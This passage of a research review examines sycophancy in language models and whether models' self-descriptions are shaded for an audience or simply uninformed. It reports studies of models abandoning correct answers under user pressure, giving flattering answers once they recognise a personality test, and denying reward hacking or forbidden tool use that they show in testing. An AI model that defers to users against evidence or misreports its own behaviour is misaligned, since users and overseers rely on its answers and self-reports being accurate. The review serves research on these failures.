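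This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, especially since both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. But Joswin and colleagues attributed every hint to a third party, and Wang and colleagues' trained models also responded to expertise when the opinion was a third party's. The studies also differ in subject and in whether the opinion comes before or after the question. Joswin and colleagues undermine the idea that models don't register expertise, but they leave open whether it matters when the user is the expert.

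They also bear on premise 1. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the right answer from the neutral run, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Guessing would have given 25%, so the probes were mostly reading a wrong answer. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the right answer. If so, the model would have no right answer left to misreport, although the high accuracy before the drop suggests that the right answer was readable in earlier layers.

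A physician's opinion can be more influential than a student's without anyone wanting to please the physician, who isn't part of the conversation. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure", and measured how much each version increased the rate of wrong answers to trivia questions.

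| Model | Verified source | Expert user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

An impersonal source influenced GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 a great deal, while the user had almost no influence. Three other open-weight models, not shown here, responded more similarly to the two sources. "Verified" is stronger than "pretty sure", so part of the difference may reflect how certain the statements sound. Still, these results are hard to explain if models adopt wrong answers from a prompt mainly to please the user.

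Kumar and Chopra also found that the two influences are partly separate inside the model. They computed one activation direction for endorsement by a source and another for endorsement by a user. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 69.6 points and with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. The influences were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did.

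The two directions were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared part represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder represents who did. If so, much of what looks like deference to the user is a response to endorsement in general.

The content of a suggestion also matters. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented wrong answers as the user's own view ("My take: ...") and varied the justification. An argument written to contain fallacies reduced accuracy much less than a mistaken answer that another model had produced for the same exercise. The user was the speaker in both cases, so the difference must come from what the user said.

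### Updating on the user's word

If an opinion is evidence, a model may be right to change its answer. Suppose that in the neutral run a model gives helium a probability of 90%, hydrogen 4%, and each of two other options 3%. A user who is right 70% of the time, and equally likely to make each possible mistake, says hydrogen. If the answer is hydrogen, the probability of the user saying so is 0.7, and if it is anything else, 0.1. Bayes' rule gives

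$$P(\text{hydrogen} \mid \text{user says hydrogen}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.04}{0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.96} \approx 0.23$$

Helium falls to about 73% but is still the best answer. Hydrogen would overtake it only if the user were right more than 88% of the time. If the user were guessing among the four options, their answer would provide no evidence, and the probabilities shouldn't change.

So a rational update depends on how confident the model was and how reliable the user is, while deference depends on neither. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) formalizes this contrast. An honest response reports the model's own signal, a sycophantic one reports the user's view whatever that signal is, and $\lambda$ is the share of responses that are sycophantic. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model in the example would answer hydrogen about half the time, whether the user was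 a professor or was guessing. However, the formal model assumes that sycophancy works this way, so it isn't evidence that models keep such a signal.

A knowledge screen doesn't rule out rational updating. If a model is 80% sure of helium and puts the other 20% on hydrogen, it should switch to hydrogen when a user who is right more than 57% of the time suggests it. Joswin and colleagues' models may therefore have been reasonable to trust a physician over their own answers to medical questions. The hints were always wrong, but nothing in a single prompt revealed that.

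In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate updating from deference by asking models for probabilities in three conditions. The prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a third party identified only by a first name, or the same opinion stated as the user's. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was culturally acceptable. The table shows the shift in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, towards the stated opinion.

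| Model | Shift for a third party | Additional shift for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, an additional shift of 1.16 would raise the probability to 76%, while a shift of 0.08 would raise it only to 52%. The user therefore had a separate effect in all six models, but it was large only in the small models. GPT-4o mini responded mostly to the fact that somebody held the opinion.

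Neither the user nor the third party had any stated expertise, which makes it harder to explain the extra shift as a rational update. But a user asking about a situation may know more about it than a stranger does. Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model's probability should have been, given its own earlier estimates, and found that agreeing with the user sometimes brought a model closer to that figure. This happened when the model had responded too weakly to the other evidence. A shift caused by deference can therefore still make a model more consistent.

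The reasoning that models write out gives some support to both explanations. Duszenko identified sentences where one Llama model's reasoning turned towards the user's answer. In 22% of them, the model treated the user's suggestion as a constraint, while in only 6% it put validating the user ahead of being correct. Joswin and colleagues give an example that looks less like updating. Asked about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly worked out that bicarbonate in the urine would be low, then chose the physician's option, in which it was high. If the hint had changed the model's view of the case, its reasoning should have changed too. But written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer.

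### Audience-directed without intent

An answer can be called "audience-directed" if it changes with who will read it or what that reader would like to hear, while the question, the suggested answer and the evidence for that suggestion stay the same. This doesn't require the model to intend to please anyone. The cause could be a habit left by training.

Most sycophancy experiments vary the user's beliefs but not their wishes, so they don't test whether answers depend on those wishes. A student who writes "I think it's B" before an exam would probably want to be corrected if B is wrong. An experiment could keep that opinion fixed and vary whether the user welcomes disagreement.

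*From Preference Data to Personalization* comes closer to showing that sycophantic answers are aimed at the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. A profile describes the user and usually adds little evidence for the user's claim. But conversations containing personal information also increased agreement when they came from a different person, so the models weren't simply fitting their answers to the current user. They may agree more readily whenever the context is personal.

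The wording of sycophantic replies probably won't settle whether they are aimed at the user. *Gotta Catch them all* compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, although the modes were perfectly separable in the model's activations from layer 14 onward.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a more direct test. It attributes a wrong answer to different sources, has an outside source contradict the user with another wrong answer, and varies who sees the model's reply. If the model agrees with the user only when the user can see the reply, the audience is affecting the answer. If it agrees just as often when the user can't see the reply, the user's opinion has more likely changed the answer itself.

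## The view that self-descriptions are shaded for the audience

Premise 4 is that the kind of process behind sycophantic answers also affects what models say about themselves. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, suggest that a sycophantic model favours what a particular user finds desirable, while a model that describes itself flatteringly on a questionnaire favours what society in general finds desirable. They present this as a conceptual similarity and don't test whether one process produces both.

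Psychologists can test whether people are shading their answers for an audience by changing the audience and seeing whether the answers change too.

### Public and anonymous answers

Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, gave 100 people several scales that measure how favourably respondents present themselves, and compared their scores under anonymous and public conditions. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most when answers were public.

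Paulhus later developed a 40-item questionnaire with a separate scale for each kind of answer. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives "I am a completely rational person" as a sample item for self-deceptive enhancement and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" for impression management. Someone can sincerely believe the first statement even if it is false, but a person who denies the second probably remembers laughing at such a joke.

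Impression management and self-deception can't always be separated neatly. Lautenschlager and Flaherty (1990), in *Computer Administration of Questions*, varied whether people answered anonymously and whether they used a computer or paper. They expected only impression management scores to change, but self-deception scores changed too. So when people's answers change with the audience, that is good evidence of impression management, but not proof.

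The same test can be applied to models. If a model's self-descriptions are impression management, they should change with the listener while the model and the question stay the same. The model would tell a customer who wants reassurance that it rarely gives in to pressure, and would report more faults to a tester who hopes to find them. If the model has a mistaken but sincere view of itself, or training has made a flattering sentence likely, both listeners should hear much the same thing.

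### When a model can recognise a personality test

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence of a shift. The researchers gave eight models a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 5. People generally consider it desirable to score high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism, which covers worry and vulnerability to stress.

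Without naming an audience, the researchers varied how many questions the model saw at once. They opened a new session for each batch so that the model couldn't refer to questions from earlier batches. A single question about making friends could appear in any conversation, but twenty such questions together look like a personality test. The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Size of shift in human standard deviations |
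|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. With batches of ten, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations in GPT-4, 0.98 in Llama 3, 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 in Llama 2. Larger and more recent models generally shifted more.

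Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the model recognising that someone is assessing its personality. When they showed models five random items and asked where these came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 saw only one question, telling it that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions did. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the number of questions stayed the same.

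They also ruled out a simpler cause, that GPT-4 agrees with more statements when it sees many at once. When they rewrote every item in reverse, so that agreeing would lower the score on a trait, the shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations but stayed in the desirable direction. Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the randomness of the output made little difference.

However, the single-question answers are a poor baseline. On four of the five traits, GPT-4's scores began within about 0.3 points of 3, the middle of the scale. The model may have had no self-description to shade, and then produced a favourable one once the questions gave it more context. Calling the shift a bias assumes that the single-question answers were the accurate ones, and the experiment did not check them against the model's behaviour.

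Newer models still give favourable answers. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was slightly below the human average of 3.18. These figures don't show whether the answers depend on who is asking.

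### Health questionnaires

A later study with a similar design found shifts in the same direction, but they look less like shading. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four models from 2024 to answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. The models saw the items either one at a time or all together, with 100 trials in each condition. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models, next to published averages for people.

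| Questionnaire | Desirable direction | Items alone | Items together | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Low | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | 2.7–3.2 |
| Depression | Low | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | 2.7–3.1 |
| Alcohol use | Low | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle | High | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

Showing the items together moved the score significantly in the desirable direction in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, and in all 14 it also moved the score closer to the human average. When the models saw the items alone, they described a member of the public with moderate to severe anxiety and depression, which is an implausible guess about someone chosen at random. They may simply have made a better guess when they saw the whole questionnaire.

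O'Malley includes the human averages only for orientation, and they come from particular countries, so they can't establish which answers are correct. But one of the two exceptions also fits this reading better. GPT-4o mini began below the human average for alcohol use and moved in the undesirable direction, reporting more drinking when the items appeared together (5.2 points, up from 2.5).

O'Malley also considers explanations that don't involve evaluation. A longer prompt may shift the model into a clinical style of writing, or a mixture of positive and negative items may pull its answers towards the middle of the scale. The mixture of items can't explain the alcohol scores, which moved in opposite directions in different models.

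### Telling a model to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues made the request for shading explicit. They invented 50 people with known Big Five profiles and described one of them in each prompt. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then answered as that person, once under an instruction to be as honest as possible and once under an instruction to give "a really good impression". For each trait, the researchers calculated

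$$d = g\,\frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is one invented person's score under the second instruction minus their score under the first, $\bar{\Delta}$ is its average over the 50 people and $s_{\Delta}$ is its standard deviation. The sign $g$ is −1 for neuroticism and 1 for the other traits, so a positive $d$ always means a more favourable profile. The measure rewards consistency. With invented figures, an average shift of 0.6 gives a $d$ of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.5 if it is 1.2. A large $d$ therefore doesn't have to mean that the answers moved far, and it isn't comparable with the human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues report.

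In one format, the models rated 60 statements one by one. In the other, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which fitted better, and by how much. The statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, such as "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily". Someone who wants to look good can agree with both when rating them separately but has to favour one in a pair. Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the desirability ratings used to match the statements. Their ratings of 100 trait adjectives correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

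With separate ratings, the instruction to impress produced a significant favourable shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, although some models still shifted by more than a negligible amount. The pairs recovered the profiles the researchers had assigned somewhat less accurately, but for most models the correlation between assigned and estimated scores stayed above 0.5, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. The comparison slightly disadvantages the pairs, because they yield 30 answers instead of 60.

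This shows that models can shade a self-description when told to, even when given an accurate profile. But the profile belongs to an invented person, and premise 4 requires models to shade their self-descriptions without being told to. Instructed and uninstructed shading may work differently, just as sycophancy and instructed lying overlapped only partly in Pandey's comparison.

Matched pairs also do not separate impression management from self-deceptive enhancement. Respondents who sincerely believe that they are both tidy and sociable have to favour one statement, just as respondents who are managing impressions do. The format limits favourable answers of both kinds, which improves the questionnaire but does not show why the answers are favourable.

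### What models claim about deference

Human personality tests may not describe how models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Contreras derived five scales from the answers. One measures deference, a model's tendency to stay within the request and withhold its own judgment.

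Every model rejected a deferential description of itself, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. These self-descriptions may be flattering, since models often side with mistaken users. The scores alone can't establish this, because the scale covers more than sycophantic agreement and Contreras didn't measure how often these models gave in to users.

To compare the self-ratings with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Across the five scales, the average correlation between a model's self-rating and its human rating was only 0.09. For deference it was −0.10, but the human ratings of deference were unreliable. The result for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse requests, is more informative because people and a panel of AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded (a correlation of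 0.63). The models' self-ratings of guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

A low correlation means that the self-ratings put the models in the wrong order, not that the ratings are too favourable. The correlation could be perfect even if every model understated its deference by one point. It could also be close to zero when the ratings are not too favourable on average, if half the models overstated their deference and half understated it.

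Some of the self-ratings are also hard to explain as attempts to impress. Gemma 3 27B gave itself 1.49 out of 5 on responsiveness, which Contreras describes as capturing a broad idea of a good assistant, and 4.35 on verbosity, which covers habits such as disclaimers and preambles. A model that generally shaded its self-ratings to impress would probably have rated itself high on responsiveness and low on verbosity.

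Contreras suggests that training after pretraining shapes how models describe themselves without making the description match their behaviour. This explanation doesn't require models to adjust their descriptions for an audience, and the study didn't vary the audience.

### Impressions of the user

The result that most resembles impression management concerns models' descriptions of other people. In *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025), three small models wrote messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Each model then read its own messages and classified the writers as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. In the first-person version, the user sent the message and then asked "What is your impression of me?" In the third-person version, the model judged the writer of a text. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the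 trait it had been given for the message.

| Model | Warmth, first person | Warmth, third person | Competence, first person | Competence, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 47.7% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The first-person results were close to chance because the models nearly always gave the positive answer. About 48% of the generated messages came from warm traits and 52% from competent ones, so a model that called everyone warm and competent would score about the same as the two Llama models.

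Deas and McKeown also trained probes to read the traits from the models' activations as the models processed the messages. The probes were 80% to 90% accurate for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence, which was better than the models' stated answers, even those in the third person. They also did better than classifiers that only counted words. So when a user asks for the model's impression, the model tends to give a compliment, although its activations contain the information needed for a less flattering answer.

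An audience effect would produce this gap between the first-person and third-person prompts, since the listener is the person under discussion only in the first-person prompt. But the prompts also differ in format. The first-person prompt is a conversation, while the third-person prompt presents a text for analysis, which may be an easier task. Having a third party ask about the user's message within the same conversation would help separate these explanations.

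As with other probes, a successful reading doesn't show that the model has formed an unfavourable opinion and is holding it back. Deas and McKeown found that the probe readings predicted the quality of the model's replies and how much it hedged. The information is therefore at least related to behaviour, but they didn't intervene on it to test whether it affects the answer.

Base models didn't necessarily show the same preference for positive impressions, so the compliments may come from assistant training. But complimenting the user is closer to the praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguished from sycophantic agreement than to self-description.

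### Changing what the listener wants

Researchers could test premise 4 directly by asking a model the same question about itself while changing the listener. They could borrow a manipulation from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*.

That 2026 paper is about voting in groups. One version of its prompt states that the model's vote will be visible to the other members, and the other states that the ballot is secret. In a second pair of prompts, one states that the vote will count in the model's performance review, and the other states that it will not. The same sentences could come before a question about the model's own honesty.

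A better test would give the listeners opposite wishes, because varying only whether they see the answer wouldn't show what the model is responding to. Two users could ask, "How often do you abandon a correct answer when a user objects?" One says they are about to rely on the model and would like some reassurance. The other says they collect examples of weaknesses and would be pleased to hear one. If the model is managing impressions, it should report a lower figure to the first user than to the second. Mentioning weaknesses might itself suggest that the model has some, so a control could attribute the same wishes to someone who will never see the reply.

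Some evidence suggests that models' answers depend on whom the question is about. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, and asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement. But the audience was the same for both questions.

A model could describe itself in a way that suits its listener without concealing anything. People shade their answers on personality tests, and models learn from text that people wrote. A model that recognises a test and predicts how a test-taker would respond will therefore give shaded answers, whether or not it represents anything less flattering about itself. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the effect they found depends on how well known the Big Five are, and therefore on how often they appear in training data, which fits this explanation.

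A model's self-description can also change with the setting and be accurate each time. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test is right to describe itself as more careful there. Even if its behaviour in that setting contradicted the description, training could have taught the model to give the favourable answer without the model having any internal representation that contradicts it.

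Premise 4 also requires that the shading of self-descriptions share a process with sycophantic agreement. The best-understood mechanism for sycophantic agreement doesn't transfer easily to self-descriptions. The opinion heads described by Chen and colleagues seem to carry a reference to an answer the user has named, and a user who asks "Are you honest?" hasn't named one.

Researchers could supply the missing reference by having the user first write "I think you often give in to pressure" or "I think you rarely give in to pressure". If the model agreed with both, and silencing the opinion heads stopped this, sycophantic agreement would extend to claims about the model itself. Researchers could then silence the same heads and ask the question without stating an opinion. If the flattering answer remained, it would have a different cause.

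## The view that models lack the self-knowledge a misreport requires

A model can learn from text that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and researchers can check its answer in a neutral run. It is much harder for the model to know how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. This is a rate over many conversations, and the training text is unlikely to contain it because nobody could measure it before the model existed. Premise 3 requires models to represent facts of this kind about themselves.

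In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar suggest why such a representation may be missing. A model's upcoming answer is present in the activations of the run that produces it. Its tendency across situations exists only as the behaviour its weights produce, so it may not be represented in any single run. Similarly, people blink at a certain rate without keeping track of it. Blandfort and Pawar present this as a hypothesis and didn't examine any model's internals, but their behavioural experiments are the best evidence against premise 3.

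### Asking models to predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations covering sycophancy, demographic bias, factual accuracy, reward hacking (choosing a wrong answer that earns more points), lying under pressure, forbidden tool use, and the conduct of simulated airline and corporate agents. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

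Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is one MMLU subject, and the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when a user insists on a different option. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. The table shows the average correlations. The last column replaces each model's predictions with the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

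| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

A model that saw only a description gave an almost useless account of where it would misbehave. Seeing the test questions helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked about AI agents in general instead of itself. The average of the other models' answers was a better predictor still, although averaging has an advantage over a single answer because it removes some noise. The best predictor was the other models' average measured behaviour, which correlated with a model's own behaviour at +0.53 and didn't require asking the models anything.

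In a test of sycophancy, Llama-3.3-70B was given a description of one subject and predicted that it would switch to the user's answer in 0% of cases. It predicted the same for a capable AI assistant. It also predicted 0% for itself in every other subject, although its measured rates varied. When researchers showed it the test questions with the user's objections, its predictions, averaged within each subject, correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. Other models' measured rates correlated with Llama's behaviour more strongly, at +0.37, and this comparison used no predictions from Llama.

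### Was there anything to know?

A low correlation could also mean that the measurements were noisy, or that all models behave alike and there was nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well a perfect predictor could score given the sampling noise, and called this the ceiling, $c$. They then estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model,

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

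where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. With invented figures of 0.6 for the correlation and 0.9 for the ceiling, about 56% of the reliable variation would be specific to the model.

Only an estimated 4% or so of the variation in factual accuracy was specific to the model, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, so a model's failure to predict its own accuracy is weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. The estimate was about 97% for policy violations by the airline agent, but the models saw only the start of each conversation, so poor predictions may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange. Demographic bias is a fairer test, because about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model and the models saw everything they would have to respond to. Their predictions about themselves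 correlated with their behaviour at +0.26, and so did their predictions about AI agents in general.

If a model's answers contained self-knowledge, they should also fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When models could see the test questions, their answers fitted their own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. Models also predicted their own remaining rates from a record of their past behaviour no better than they predicted another model's rates from that model's record. In one test, six models predicted the subjects in which Llama-3.3-70B would answer correctly, and Llama's own predictions were the least accurate.

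These correlations measure whether a model can tell where it misbehaves, while a self-description such as "I rarely give in" is about how often it misbehaves overall. But the overall levels that models reported weren't specific to them either. A model's self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average, and other models' self-reports were too low by the same amount when compared with that model's behavior.

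Models may still have a little self-knowledge. When a model could see the test questions, its predictions about itself added some information beyond the other models' behaviour (partial correlation +0.12 overall and +0.21 for sycophancy). However, a model could achieve this by reading the questions better than the other models, without knowing anything about itself. Larger models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

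### Lower figures for oneself

One result fits impression management better than ignorance. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave figures 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the test questions. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, models gave themselves the higher figure.

The clearest case was PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool. Given a description of the test, the models consistently predicted that they would never use the tool. Their predictions about AI agents in general varied between conditions and correlated with their own behaviour at +0.26. More explicit wording also made denial more common. When the reward-hacking prompt described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points, a Gemini model's average prediction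 of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's from 44% to 8%.

This suggests a weaker version of premise 3 that doesn't require a model to know anything unique about itself. Suppose a model represents AI assistants as often giving in to users and itself as a typical assistant. If it then claims that it never gives in, the claim is a misreport because it contradicts those representations, even if this model is an exception.

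But the experiments don't show that models represent themselves as typical. A model could represent assistants in general as giving in and itself as an exception, which would be self-deceptive enhancement.

The denials on PropensityBench are also hard to explain as self-protection. When Blandfort and Pawar asked six of the models about each other by name, every model denied that any of them would use the forbidden tool. Self-protection would give a model no obvious reason to make that denial about a competitor's product.

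The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. A model asked what it "would" do tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a figure of exactly zero, whereas it estimates a frequency when asked about assistants in general. In a comparison of individual test questions, 27% of the paired answers had a zero for the model itself and a higher figure for assistants in general, while 3% had the reverse. Similarly, a person who says "I would never lie to a friend" is stating a standard as well as making a prediction, and may not have thought about how often they have kept to it.

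A lower figure is also not always less accurate. For reward hacking, the models' figures for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their figures for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. The models also understated some behaviour that isn't obviously discreditable. Their figure for how often they would hand an airline customer over to a human was 38 points too low, and 27 points below their figure for AI agents in general.

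### Trying to make denial unnecessary

Survey researchers have ways of asking about embarrassing behaviour that let people answer without incriminating themselves. If models know how often they engage in such behaviour and hide it, some of these methods might reveal the rates.

In a *list experiment*, respondents see a list of behaviours and report only how many apply to them. One version of the list includes a sensitive behaviour and the other omits it. If the average count is 2.7 with it and 2.3 without it (invented figures), about 40% of respondents engage in it, but no single answer reveals who. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, including sycophancy and PropensityBench. The rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour (confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10).

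They also changed the tone of the question. Models mostly kept denying the behaviour when the wording was formal, plain or informal. On PropensityBench, slang combined with a remark that models do this all the time led Llama 4 Maverick to admit to the behaviour in 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers then correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. Other models given the same prompt flatly denied the behaviour or gave noisy answers. Promises of anonymity didn't help. Across the variants, answers generally became less accurate when prompts pushed models to admit more. One would expect the opposite if the models were holding back figures they knew.

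Another method, randomised response, lets the respondent avoid a direct answer. It yielded some information about sycophancy in one model, but only through how often the model took the evasive option. Some models consistently rated themselves most resistant to sycophancy in the subjects where they gave in most. Ratings that are consistently wrong still contain information, so these models may have access to something related to their behaviour, perhaps the difficulty of the subject, and misread what it implies.

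Together, the tests make it unlikely that most models have an accurate account of themselves that they would give if they didn't need to deny anything. They can't rule out concealment, though. List experiments work on people because they remove the reason to fear exposure, but a model trained to deny misconduct might do so out of habit even when no one could trace the answer. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their manipulations can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. The same text could come from a model that consistently conceals its behaviour, one that sincerely repeats a secondhand description of AI assistants, or one that makes its answer up.

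In the item-informed tests, the model sees the exact question and the user's objection, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood what the researchers were asking about. If it still predicts its own behavior no better than that of AI agents in general, it either lacks the relevant self-knowledge or doesn't use it.

### Personality scores that don't predict behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 instruction-tuned models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour. The models completed a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, questions used to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer.

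Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction psychologists find in people, where chance would give 50%. That share was somewhat higher for larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

These results count less directly against premise 3 than those of Blandfort and Pawar. Han and colleagues tested whether traits predict a model's behaviour as they predict a person's. Agreeable people may be more likely to give in to others, but a model could correctly describe itself as warm and cooperative without being any more sycophantic. The analysis for each model also relied on differences between prompts, temperature settings and repeated runs. If a model's character hardly changes between runs, there is little real variation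 for its self-descriptions to reflect. And the moral dilemmas had no correct answers, so giving in on them isn't sycophantic agreement.

In a second, more informative experiment, Han and colleagues prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona and tested whether questionnaire scores or behaviour revealed the persona. Self-reported agreeableness revealed it strongly, with standardised regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, depending on the persona's wording. Sycophancy revealed it weakly and inconsistently, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. A prompt can therefore greatly change a model's claims about its character while hardly changing how it treats a user who disagrees.

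We would expect this result if self-descriptions don't draw on any representation of behaviour. But a job applicant who reads that the company wants agreeable people might also change their questionnaire answers without changing their behaviour, so the experiment can't distinguish ignorance from impression management.

### What models can report about themselves

There is also evidence that models have some access to their own workings. The clearest is in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's residual stream and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Lindsey had chosen the concept, so the right answer was known. When the injection was at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept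 about 20% of the time, before writing anything they could have inferred it from. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about 0%.

Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and does not settle on a mechanism. A rival explanation, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes to Lederman and Mahowald, is that the injected concept makes the prompt look unusual and the model detects the mismatch. Either way, the models reported a momentary state that was present in the same run as their answer. A tendency to give in to users need not be present in that way, so the result doesn't extend to traits.

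Lindsey's criteria are still useful for traits. One of them, *grounding*, requires that the description would change if the thing described were different. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct but may only be repeating what training taught it. The same could be true of a model that calls itself honest.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own responses. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option, then ran the prompt separately to check. Models did poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of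 the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, so the advantage wasn't due to one model being more capable.

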